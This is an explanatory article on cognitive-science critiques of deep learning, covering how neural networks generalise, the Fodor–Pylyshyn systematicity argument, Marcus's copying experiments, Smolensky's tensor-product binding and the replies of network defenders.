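# Cognitive-science critiques of deep learning: whether neural networks generalise well enough to be trusted

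## What it means for a neural network to generalise

A neural network is a computer system built from many simple connected units. It learns from examples through a training procedure that adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the network's outputs match the examples well enough. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses networks with many layers of units, and it produced the image classifiers, translation systems and chatbots now in everyday use. A network generalises when it performs correctly on cases that were not in its training data. Almost every use of the technology depends on this, since people already have the answers to the training examples.

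Cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists, has contributed to neural network research from early on. In *Philosophy of Cognitive Science In the Age of Deep Learning*, Millière (2024) traces the history from 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved that networks of idealised neurons can in principle compute any logical function, through Frank Rosenblatt's trainable "perceptron" of 1958, to a revival in the 1980s under the name connectionism. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that connectionist theories leave out the internal representations, built from reusable parts, that thought needs. Cognitive scientists have disputed this point ever since, while neural networks have grown to billions and even trillions of weights.

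### How a network learns

Each unit receives numbers from the units that feed into it, multiplies each by the weight of the connection, adds the results and passes on a value that depends on the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry explains the usual training method, backpropagation, with a network that sorts photographs of faces into male and female. The weights start out random. The procedure feeds in a photograph, one number per pixel, compares the output with the correct label, and adjusts every weight slightly to bring the output closer to that label. In symbols, a weight *w* becomes *w* − η × ∂E/∂*w*, where E is the error, ∂E/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases, and η is a small step size. The procedure then repeats these steps with the next photograph. After many rounds, the network may correctly label all the training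 photographs and, if training has gone well, photographs of people who were not among them.

No one specifies what the network should look for in a face. This is the method's appeal, but also the source of the dispute, because training adjusts the weights in whatever way reduces the error, which may not be what a person would have had in mind.

A large language model learns in the same way, with the text supplying both the inputs and the correct answers. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a training text contains "dogs chase cats". A network that gave "cats" a probability of 0.5 after "dogs chase" has an error of about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.01 has an error of about 4.6. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens. Most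 current models are transformers, a design in which each position in a text can draw information directly from other positions. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) explains that older language networks had to compress everything that came earlier into a single running summary.

Language models are first trained to predict text, which is a stand-in for what users want, since nobody can write that down as a formula. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions, and often to write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before answering. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* that researchers only partly understand the resulting abilities, and so have to test for them afterwards.

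### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

In the standard test of generalisation, researchers shuffle all their examples, train the network on most of them and test it on the rest. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reports that this was common practice in language processing for decades, and that the only requirement was that the test examples differ from the training examples. A random split does expose a network that has merely stored its examples. But shuffling draws both sets from the same mixture, so most test cases closely resemble some of the training data. The score therefore measures in-distribution generalisation, meaning performance on new cases from the same source.

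Much of the mathematics of learning assumes that training data and new data come from the same distribution. The "probably approximately correct" framework, for example, is used to analyse when a system trained on a random sample will probably make few errors on new data. Ilievski and colleagues say that there are no guarantees in the general case for out-of-distribution data, which come from a different source from the training data.

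Sources can differ in more than one way. If *x* is an input and *y* the correct output, the probability of meeting the pair is

p(*x*, *y*) = p(*x*) × p(*y* | *x*),

that is, how often the input turns up, times how likely that output is to be the correct one for it. Either factor can change. A translation system trained on edited prose and then used on internet posts meets different inputs, although the right translation of any given sentence is what it always was; Hupkes and colleagues call this covariate shift. "Who is the president of the United States?" is the same input before and after an election and may have a different right answer, which is a case of label shift.

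Ilievski and colleagues give an example of a network that looks competent until its data come from a different source. A classifier might learn to tell oranges from avocados by colour alone. If every orange in the photographs is orange and every avocado is green, training won't penalise this, and the classifier will score extremely well on a test set drawn from the same photographs. But it will label a green, unripe orange an avocado. Colour here is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't the feature the classifier was meant to learn, and that fails when conditions change.

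Developers of large language models often keep the training data private, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a test question is out-of-distribution, or even whether it appeared word for word in the training text. This makes test scores even weaker grounds for relying on a model.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

As with the orange and the avocado, the same evidence can be consistent with more than one generalisation. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a single example. Learners are told that the string "1, 2 → 3" is valid and have to guess what other strings are. One proposes "3, 4 → 5", thinking that the string is about counting. Another proposes "3, 4 → 3", thinking that valid strings reuse the characters of the original.

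More examples help less than one might hope. If the training data contain "1, 2 → 3" and "2, 3 → 4", at least two different rules fit both examples.

| Input | Rule A: add one to the second number | Rule B: add two to the first number |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 (training) | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3 (training) | 4 | 4 |
| 6, 7 (new, consecutive) | 8 | 8 |
| 5, 9 (new, not consecutive) | 10 | 7 |

As long as every pair consists of consecutive numbers, neither a million more examples nor a random test split will distinguish between the rules. A pair like 5, 9 will, but the training data still do not determine which answer is right. That depends on what the person who made up the examples intended.

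A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to prefer one rule over another when both fit the data. A child who hears the word "cup" used for a red mug, and then applies it to a blue mug but not to a red ball, has a bias towards shape over colour. A network's bias can come from its design, from a penalty on large weights, or from earlier training, including meta-learning, in which the network practises on many small tasks to get better at learning new ones. Every learner needs some bias. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learners do equally well on average across every possible distribution of data, so a learner can only generalise well in some kinds of world at the expense of others. Cognitive scientists dispute which biases networks have, and whether those are the ones that serve people so well.

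### The structure in question

The critics have in mind a rule that works on parts and can take new parts. Russin and colleagues explain it with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, which has ten names and ten predicates and so 100 possible sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Nobody could tell the two apart on those 100 sentences. But if both then learn what "Zoe sings" means, where "Zoe" is a new name, only the speaker with the rule will also understand "Zoe sleeps". This ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts is called compositional generalisation, and most people use it whenever they are introduced to somebody.

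Systematicity is the property that having one ability means having related ones too. For example, anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs", and Griffiths and colleagues remark that it would be odd to find a person who understood only one of them.

Productivity is the capacity to produce and process an unlimited number of new structures, including longer ones. English speakers can extend "It's raining" to "She knows that it's raining" and then to "He believes that she knows that it's raining", and the grammar sets no limit on how many times they can do this. Speakers do lose track of some long constructions, and researchers disagree about whether this shows a limit on their productivity or only on their memory.

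An abstraction is a concept or rule that applies across cases that differ on the surface. For example, "grandparent" means the parent of a parent in any family, whatever its members look like. A symbolic system, such as an ordinary computer program, stores explicit symbols and applies rules to them according to their form, so it can be built with this kind of generality. A program given the grandparent rule and a list of who is whose parent will find the grandparents in a family its programmer has never heard of. A neural network has only its weights, and has to arrive at something equivalent by adjusting them to reduce error.

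To judge whether a neural network has generalised, it helps to distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, the behaviour observed on an occasion, as linguists have done since Noam Chomsky. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows how to conjugate "swim" and has made a slip. By contrast, an English speaker who fails to follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

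Firestone wants the same care in judging machines. A network may score low because of how the test collects its answers, and it may score high by using a shortcut. A defender can abuse the distinction by attributing any failure to "performance". The safeguard is to name the suspected obstacle, remove it and test again.

### Three positions

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that structure must be built in. They hold that thought needs symbols with parts and rules that operate on those parts, and that there is no reason to expect systematic behaviour from a design that lacks them. If a network did behave systematically, they argue, it would merely be a symbolic system implemented in different machinery.

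Their opponents answer that a network with no built-in explicit rules can learn structure if it gets enough data and the right kind of training. Griffiths and colleagues argue that current networks already show much of this structure, and that people show less of it than the classical argument assumes.

Others would combine networks with explicit programs, an approach usually called neurosymbolic AI. Ilievski and colleagues see it as a way to keep the networks' strength on large, messy data while adding rules and background knowledge that people can inspect.

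### Three questions

People on all sides tend to conflate whether networks are good models of the mind, whether they generalise, and whether anyone can rely on them. Hupkes and colleagues, who reviewed more than 400 papers on generalisation in language processing, found similarly mixed motives. Some researchers want to know whether a system generalises as a person would, some whether it has learned the intended task, some in what settings it is fit for use, and some whether it is fair to different groups of people. One experiment can serve several of these purposes, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

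A system can generalise well enough to be trusted without generalising as people do. People rely on a pocket calculator because it gives correct results even for sums that nobody has entered before, but no psychologist takes it for a model of how people do arithmetic. A network that reproduced human slips in arithmetic would be a better model of people but less reliable for calculation. Hupkes and colleagues mention programs that identify which language a text is in, which already generalise better than people do and would hardly be useful otherwise. Ilievski and colleagues argue that for people who work alongside an AI system, it is enough that the system's results fit human concepts, whatever process led to them.

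Whether a network can be relied on depends on the job as well as on how well it generalises. A network that generalises poorly may still be dependable where the inputs hardly vary, such as reading printed labels under the same lamp all day. Good generalisation on average may not be enough for work in which a rare error does serious harm and nobody is in a position to catch it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about the mind, but it also leads to a prediction that engineers can use. It doesn't matter to an engineer whether a network "merely" implements a symbolic system, as long as it does so dependably. But if networks lack rules that work on parts, they should fail on new combinations of familiar words, on inputs longer than those in training, and on familiar patterns filled with unfamiliar content. Testing on a random split of the data gives little warning of these failures.

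## The critics' case: thought needs rules over variables

A variable is a placeholder that anything of the right kind can fill. English speakers form the progressive of a verb by adding "-ing" to its stem, and the stem is a variable, since the rule also works on newly coined verbs. The critics believe that much of thought depends on rules like this, and that ordinary neural networks don't start out with such rules or reliably learn them. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) argued this from what a theory of the mind has to explain. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued it in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998) from the equations by which networks learn.

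### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Their first premise is that thought is systematic. They ask the reader to imagine learning English from an enormous phrase book. Such a learner could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, then people who understand both sentences can think both thoughts, so thought is systematic too.

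Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim to animals. An unsystematic animal might learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but be unable to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They concede that whether any animals are like this is an empirical question, but bet that such animals are rare. They also extend the claim to inference, arguing that anyone who can infer "John went to the store" from a sentence about John and one other person going there, and from one about John and three others, can also infer it from one about John and two others.

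Fodor and Pylyshyn could have started from productivity instead, but connectionists had already rejected it. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led the connectionist revival, pointed out that hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and doubted that unlimited structure is essential to human thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn blame limited memory for the difficulty, since people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper. They add that "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" also puts clauses inside clauses but is easy to follow. Systematicity lets them avoid this dispute, because even someone who thinks that human abilities are strictly finite has to explain why they come in related groups.

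The second premise is that symbolic systems explain this. Suppose a grammar contains the noun phrases "John" and "the girl" and the verb "loves", and allows any noun phrase on either side of the verb. Anyone who has this grammar can form "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". If thoughts consist of mental symbols arranged in the same way, anyone who can think one of these thoughts has the parts and the rule needed for the others.

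The parts must also keep their meanings from one combination to the next. Knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" mean doesn't help someone understand "the man kicked the bucket" when it means that he died. If most language worked like that idiom, simple reasoning would fail. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This follows only if "slower than" means the same thing each time.

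The third premise is that networks give no such explanation. In a network of the 1980s, one unit might stand for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John". The researcher's labels for these units share words, but the labels have no effect on the network, and nothing about the first unit requires the second to exist. Splitting the units into features such as "John as lover" and "the girl as loved" doesn't help, because "John as lover" is then no more closely related to "John as loved" than to "has a handle". Training strengthens connections according to which things have occurred together, so a network could in principle end up with any assortment of abilities. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind with such an assortment "punctate", and say that punctate minds don't occur.

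A connectionist could stipulate that every network with the first unit also has the second. Critics reply that something would have to enforce this stipulation, and that the only known mechanism for doing so is a symbolic system.

*Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) sets out the dilemma this leaves for their opponents. Either network models only associate unstructured representations and so cannot account for much of cognition, or they process structured ones and so describe how the brain implements a symbolic system, adding nothing at the level of thought. Similarly, a computer's wiring diagram explains how the machine runs programs, but not which program is running. Fodor and Pylyshyn have no objection to the brain being a network that implements a symbolic system.

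The third premise came under attack first. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already tried many times to give networks structured representations, so the two sides could not be divided over whether representations had structure. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed one of the best-known methods, the tensor product. In an example from Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, the pattern 110 stands for John and 011 for the role of agent, the one who loves. Multiplying the agent pattern by each digit of John's pattern in turn gives three rows, 011, 011 and 000, and a grid of nine units holding these values represents "John is the agent". The same method can represent John in any other role, or anyone else as the agent.

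A network that works this way is systematic by design. It is harder to settle whether it is a rival to a symbolic system or an implementation of one. In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum argue that such a network can simulate combining parts but doesn't preserve the identity of the original patterns for "John" and "agent", which counts against calling it an implementation.

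### Why behaving systematically is not enough

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, argue that much of the later literature has answered the wrong question. They were responding to a claim that a trained network had met the challenge. They report that the network fails some tests of systematic behaviour, but their main objection is that systematic behaviour alone would not have met the challenge.

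They imagine a population of minds whose language has exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If *a* is Ann, *b* is Bill and *R* is "sees", these mean that Ann sees herself, Ann sees Bill, Bill sees Ann and Bill sees himself. The easiest way to build such a mind is probably to store the four sentences in a list. Each mind would then behave with perfect systematicity and pass a test of all four sentences.

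But a list can have three entries as easily as four, so it doesn't explain why every mind in the population has all four sentences. The rule "any name, then *R*, then any name" explains this, since two names in two places make exactly four sentences. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that the brain may well use the list, but they argue that explaining why the list is always complete requires describing the sentences as having parts.

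Symbolic systems can be unsystematic too, which weakens the explanation. If the rule allows only *a* in the first position, the language contains only aRa and aRb. Goodale and Mascarenhas admit this, but answer that the restricted rule is more complicated and would need special justification, so symbolic systems are systematic "by default". Their argument then depends on a preference for simpler rules. An opponent can reply that training might give a network a similar preference, which would explain the complete list just as well.

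Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what a model is for. According to *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (Guest and Martin, 2025), connectionists in the 1980s and 1990s used networks to explore what their theories implied, while many researchers since about 2010 have aimed to predict brain data and behaviour as fully as possible. Someone with the newer aim may reasonably feel that a network need only behave systematically.

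People who rely on a system also have a practical interest in whether a rule or a list explains its behaviour, because the two produce different results once the language gains a new name, as they did for the two speakers of Evans's toy language.

### A network that learns to copy

Marcus gave an example that makes it possible to check the complaint with a short calculation. A learner sees 2 → 2, 4 → 4, 6 → 6 and 8 → 8, and is then given 7. People answer 7, but a rule that copies even numbers and subtracts one from odd numbers fits the examples equally well and gives 6. Marcus asks whether a network's inductive bias leads it to the same answer as people.

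Marcus tested this with numbers written in binary, where every digit is 0 or 1 and even numbers end in 0. In the version in his later book chapter, the training inputs are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, and the correct output always copies the input. The people he asked expected 1111 to give 1111. A network with one input unit and one output unit for each digit generally gives 1110. In decimal, it turns 15 into 14, as the rule about subtracting one from odd numbers would.

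The reason lies in how training changes the weights. Take the simplest case, in which the inputs connect directly to the outputs. Each output *y* is the sum of the four inputs, each multiplied by its weight:

*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + *w*₄*x*₄.

If *t* is the correct value and the error measure is half the square of (*t* − *y*), backpropagation changes each weight as follows:

*w*ᵢ becomes *w*ᵢ + η × (*t* − *y*) × *x*ᵢ.

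The change to each weight is the step size times the error times that weight's input. In every training example the last input, *x*₄, is 0, so the change to *w*₄ is 0 however large the error is.

Suppose the four weights into the last output unit start at 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Given 1110, the unit produces 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, but the correct value is 0. With a step size of 0.1, each of the first three weights falls by 0.04 and the fourth stays at 0.1. More training brings the sum of the first three weights to zero, because the correct last digit is always 0. Given 1111, the unit then produces 0 + 0.1 = 0.1, which rounds to 0. After training, the other three output units produce 1 for this input as long as their own untrained weights are small, so the network answers 1110.

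Marcus's networks also had a layer of "hidden" units between input and output, but this doesn't solve the problem. Training still never changes the weights leading out of an input that is always 0. It also adjusts the weights into each output unit using only that unit's error, so what the network learns about copying the first three digits doesn't carry over to the last.

To address the possible objection that it is unfair to test a network on an input unit that has never been switched on, Marcus trained another network on two tasks, with an extra input to indicate which one applied. The network first learned to invert all sixteen four-digit patterns, turning each 0 into 1 and each 1 into 0, so it had often seen a final 1. It then learned to copy, again from even numbers only, but still failed to copy 1111.

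The same limit affected some of the most admired network models of the time. Marcus describes one by Geoffrey Hinton, which learned family relationships such as "Penny is the mother of Victoria". Trained on 100 of 104 facts about two families, it got three of the remaining four right in one run and all four in another. Those four facts concerned people who appeared in several other facts used in training. Marcus calls this generalisation within the "training space", the region covered by feature values that occurred in training. Each family member had a separate unit, so the unit for a new member would have untrained weights. A human told that Dweezil is Moon's sibling can conclude that Moon is Dweezil's, even without having heard of either before.

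He found the same thing with a network that predicts the next word. After training on "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", it didn't complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket". Showing it "blicket" beforehand in other sentences made no difference.

### What the copying example leaves open

The training data fit both rules, since the last digit was never 1 in any example, and Marcus accepts that the network's answer is mathematically sound. He objects that people answer differently. His evidence for adults doing the digit task is only informal questioning, though a formal study seems very unlikely to find otherwise. He also mentions a task in which people do resemble the network. When experimenters secretly altered the feedback from a computer mouse at one or two locations, people adjusted their aim mainly near those locations.

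Changing the design also changes the result. If a single input unit takes the whole number as its value, and one weight connects it to the output, training on 2, 4, 6 and 8 sets that weight to 1, and the network will copy 7 or any other number. The designer can also keep the four digits but make all four columns share one weight. Training on the first three columns then sets the weight for the last as well, so an input of 1111 gives 1111.

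Marcus himself makes the point about the single input unit, and says that simple claims like "networks cannot represent rules" are wrong. In his view, a network with one input unit implements a rule over a variable, but is less flexible as a result. It could never learn a phone book, because the numbers follow no rule. Sharing weights across the columns likewise builds in the information that the columns are alike, which the original network had no way to learn. The derivation therefore applies only to one combination of encoding, wiring and training method. It does not apply as it stands to transformers, which use the same weights at every position in a text.

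Encoding matters for words as well as digits. *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021) examines tasks that depend on whether two parts of an input are identical. The network could not generalise beyond its training set when each symbol had its own unit, as in Marcus's examples. It partly generalised when each symbol was a pattern spread over several units, so that new symbols shared features with old ones, though one can still construct inputs that such networks get wrong. Current language models break a word like "blicket" into familiar pieces, so they rarely meet a completely untrained symbol. The more pressing worry is whether they apply a rule equally well to familiar and unfamiliar items.

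### Seven-month-old infants

If people generalise freely only because of years of schooling, the examples so far show little about how the mind is built. Marcus and three colleagues therefore tested seven-month-old infants, in a study published in 1999. Each infant listened for two minutes to three-syllable "sentences" that all followed one pattern, either ABA, as in "ga na ga" and "li ti li", or ABB. The infants then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables. Half of these sentences followed the pattern the infant had heard, and half did not. After ABA training, "wo fe wo" fitted the pattern and "wo fe fe" did not.

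To test what the infants noticed, the researchers measured how long they looked at a flashing light beside the loudspeaker. They looked longer when the sentence broke the pattern. Infants could have distinguished ABB from ABA by noticing whether a syllable came twice in a row, which happens only in ABB. In a further experiment, however, they also distinguished AAB from ABB, which both contain such a repetition. The researchers concluded that infants extract rules over variables, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

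Connectionists accepted that the infants had generalised but disputed the conclusion. The new syllables might have resembled the old ones in some way that nobody had controlled for, such as loudness. If "de de li" and the new AAB sentences all went loud, loud, soft, an infant could have learned the loudness pattern. A more interesting suggestion was that infants automatically hear whether a syllable is the same as the one before. AAB is then heard as "same, different" and ABB as "different, same", and infants can tell those apart by ordinary statistical learning, whatever the syllables are.

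The second suggestion brings the two sides close together, because a detector that registers "same" for any two matching syllables, including ones it has not encountered before, already does what Marcus wants a variable to do. The two sides still disagree about where the detector comes from. Evolution may have supplied it, or a network may be able to learn it from earlier experience. An experiment on infants cannot easily settle this when they have already been listening to speech for seven months. However, the infants generalised to new material after two minutes, while the networks in Marcus's simulations could not do so with any amount of training on the same kind of examples.

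### From the structure of the mind to trust

After deep learning began to succeed commercially, the critics applied their case to working technology. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that networks lacked several things, including compositionality, causal models of the world, and an intuitive grasp of physics and of other people's minds. Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) listed ten limits, including the need for very large amounts of data and poor transfer to new situations. In *Rebooting AI: Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* (2019), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis proposed combining learning with explicit knowledge. These works all appeared before chatbots based on large language models were widely used, so their examples concern weaker systems than those people rely on now.

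The argument about minds has become more modest and more empirical. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend Fodor's 1975 "language of thought" hypothesis, which holds that people think in mental symbols with a sentence-like structure. They drop the claim that this is the only possible account, and they make little use of systematicity, partly because philosophers have already debated it at length. They also accept that the mind has other formats, such as mental images, and perhaps parts that resemble deep networks.

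They offer six properties that a language of thought would tend to have, rather than a single proof. Its parts are separable, so one can remove "square" from "pink square object" and leave the rest intact. Each part stays the same whatever role it fills, as John does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Predicates apply to subjects to form statements that are true or false, and there are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if". The symbols feed automatically into inference, and they can be abstract, standing for a bottle of no particular shape. If the hypothesis is right, these properties should occur together, so finding two of them in a mental process makes the others more likely.

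Quilty-Dunn and colleagues look for the cluster in perception, in infants and animals, and in quick intuitive judgement, because finding it there would be more surprising than finding it in speech. This is a better argument than claiming that nothing else could work, because evidence can count against it. But it is about biological minds. Even if people think in such symbols, a machine might do the same tasks by other means, and critics would need a separate argument to show that those means are less dependable.

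The critics' recent writing is about that argument. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), by Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus, replies to a claim by Chen and colleagues in *Nature* that artificial general intelligence already exists. The term originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of tasks and environments, including unfamiliar ones. Marcus and his co-authors think high scores on standard tests are poor evidence of such competence, because developers increasingly train systems on the tests themselves or on very similar material.

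The critics also revive the old distinction between behaviour and what produces it. In the 1960s psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could do it even with photographs they had never seen. Nobody concluded that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. The comparison is fair as a warning, but it doesn't settle whether language models can reason flexibly, because their successes are far more varied. Marcus and his co-authors acknowledge that these include correct solutions to some open problems in mathematics. A model cannot have copied such a solution from its training data, so it must be generalising in some way, though one success gives little idea of how it will do on the next problem.

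Some of the critics' evidence is only loosely related to generalisation. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and reports that few firms have seen a meaningful return. Those figures depend on prices, habits and management as well as on what the systems can do, and the workplace automation studies they cite date from 2023.

A more relevant study compared how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. They often classified sources the same way. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models tended to answer confidently even when the input stated that the evidence was uncertain. The rate of agreement alone would not have shown this difference, which matters most when a user needs to know whether to look further.

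## The reply: networks can learn structure from data

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either fail to explain thought or merely implement a symbolic system, and Paul Smolensky soon began looking for a way out of this dilemma. Defenders of neural networks now have a stronger reply than he did, because they can point to systems that learned to handle structure from data. They also argue that people are less systematic than the critics assume.

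### Binding words to roles

A network can represent a word as a vector, a list of numbers with one for each unit. The simplest way to represent several words at once is to add their vectors. Let John be (1, 0) and Mary be (0, 1), and leave out "loves", which is the same in both sentences. "John loves Mary" then becomes (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and "Mary loves John" becomes (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1). The sum shows who is involved but not who loves whom. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem.

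Smolensky (1990) solved it in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* by giving the roles vectors too. For example, the agent, the one who loves, could be (1, 0), and the patient, the one loved, could be (0, 1). The tensor product multiplies each number in the word's vector by each number in the role's. As in the earlier grid example, the result is a matrix with a row for each number in the word's vector and a column for each number in the role's. The sum of the matrices for all the bindings represents the sentence. In the table, semicolons separate the rows of a matrix.

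| Step | "John loves Mary" | "Mary loves John" |
|---|---|---|
| Add the word vectors | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Bind the agent | [1 0; 0 0] | [0 0; 1 0] |
| Bind the patient | [0 0; 0 1] | [0 1; 0 0] |
| Add the bindings | [1 0; 0 1] | [0 1; 1 0] |
| Multiply by the agent vector | (1, 0), John | (0, 1), Mary |
| Multiply by the patient vector | (0, 1), Mary | (1, 0), John |

The two sentences now have different matrices, and multiplying a sentence's matrix by a role vector recovers the word that fills that role. For the agent of "John loves Mary", the first row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for John.

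The answer is exact because the two role vectors are at right angles. If the patient vector were (0.6, 0.8) instead, "John loves Mary" would become [1 0; 0.6 0.8], and multiplying by the agent vector would give (1, 0.6), which is John with some of Mary mixed in. Smolensky proved that a different multiplier removes this mixing completely, as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Here the multiplier is (1, −0.75), which gives (1, 0) again.

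When there are too many roles for their vectors to stay distinct, confusion builds up gradually. By Smolensky's formula, random role vectors of 100 numbers can hold about 13 bindings before the expected interference is as large as the word itself, and vectors of 400 numbers can hold about 26. He calls this estimate very conservative. A system built this way would handle short sentences well and make mistakes on long ones, much as people do.

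The construction shows that units and weights can represent John in the same way whether he loves or is loved. The critics had said there was no reason to expect this of connectionist networks. But Smolensky designed the construction by hand, and he wrote that the learning methods of 1990 did not seem powerful enough for a network to find such representations of language on its own.

### Whether training finds the structure

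Three decades later, Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues tested this in *Neurocompositional computing*, using a task much like Marcus's copying problem. Their networks had to reproduce sequences of five digits. The training data left out every sequence with a 1 in first position, a 2 in second position and so on, so a network that was given 3, 9, 7, 4, 7 had never seen a 4 in fourth position. An older type of network, the LSTM, tended to swap neighbouring digits and answer 3, 9, 4, 7, 7. The researchers trained 100 networks of each design and counted how many copied every possible sequence correctly. None of the LSTMs did, compared with about a third of the transformers and over two thirds of the transformers with tensor products built in.

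A transformer can therefore learn a rule that covers untrained combinations of digit and position without having that rule built in. However, two out of three transformers made mistakes on this simple task, which an ordinary copying program never does. The result also supports building in some structure, which is closer to the critics' advice than to the idea that data alone is enough.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) found that tensor products closely approximated the internal vectors of networks that nobody had designed to use them, including seven language models. If they are right, networks can learn something like Smolensky's solution through training.

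This makes it puzzling that networks often do badly on new combinations. McCoy and colleagues mention networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject, which often made errors when it was the object. They suggest an explanation based on word2vec, an early system that stores one vector for each word. In word2vec, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". But word2vec is a lookup table, and training shapes each entry separately. If "queen" had been missing from the training text, its vector would have been arbitrary and the pattern would not have held. McCoy and colleagues suggest that larger networks might likewise learn structure only for the combinations that training covers, but they have not tested this.

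### What large models can do

Griffiths and colleagues argue mainly from behaviour. They say that neural networks now have the abilities once thought to show that people think in symbols, so those abilities can no longer count as evidence that people do.

Griffiths and colleagues concede that newer designs alone did not solve the problem of compositionality, since networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalise systematically. They find large language models more convincing, because these can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have occurred in training. Image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. Griffiths and colleagues describe some of this evidence as anecdotal, and we can't tell from a few impressive outputs how often a system fails.

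As evidence of productivity, defenders of neural networks point out that about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Errors could inflate this figure, since "the dog are barking" would probably count as new, but the new sentences were generally grammatical. They were less reliably true, so new structure alone gives readers little reason to trust the text. Many networks also do poorly on sequences longer than those in training, though specialised ways of encoding position and some kinds of meta-learning improve this considerably.

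As for inductive bias, Griffiths and colleagues argue that a network already trained on a large body of text, unlike one that starts with random weights, can learn a new task from a handful of examples. If so, Marcus's experiments, which began with random weights, don't show what a large language model will do with the same examples. But large models train on trillions of words, while people learn their language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million, and networks restricted to a human-sized sample are much less impressive. This counts against them as models of how children learn. It matters less to engineers, except in fields where data are scarce.

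Fodor and Pylyshyn dismissed connectionist learning as "a sort of statistical modeling" that could not yield systematic rules. In *The New Associationism*, an unpublished draft, Rothschild (2026) replies that statistical modelling has proved very powerful. The same gradual correction of errors works for language, images and games, once researchers find a way to measure how far off each answer was. Rothschild attributes these successes partly to network designs that earlier theorists of association never imagined. He leaves open how well the systems capture the systematic side of thought. His argument removes one reason for expecting failure, but only tests can show whether a particular system has learned a particular rule.

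Griffiths and colleagues admit many failures. Image models sometimes attach a property to the wrong object, and have trouble with many attributes at once or with rare combinations. Common patterns in the training data can interfere with a language model's reasoning. Changes in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a model to give an unsafe response to a dangerous request. This last failure is particularly relevant to trust, because a rule against helping with dangerous requests should apply however the user writes them.

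### Symbols for the problem, networks for the process

Griffiths and colleagues argue that logic and grammar are still useful even if networks can do all this. They draw on a distinction from the vision scientist David Marr. Aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers, bones and muscles explain how they do it. Similarly, a symbolic system may describe the problem a mind has to solve and the ideal solution, while a network describes how the mind approximates that solution. This means someone can reason logically without having rules of logic written in their head.

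The proposal explains why symbolic theories have been so useful without requiring symbols in the underlying mechanism. It also fits the awkward fact that networks show these abilities only after training on material that symbolic systems produced, such as human language, computer code and mathematics. A critic can reply that this leaves unexplained how human minds were able to invent the code and the mathematics.

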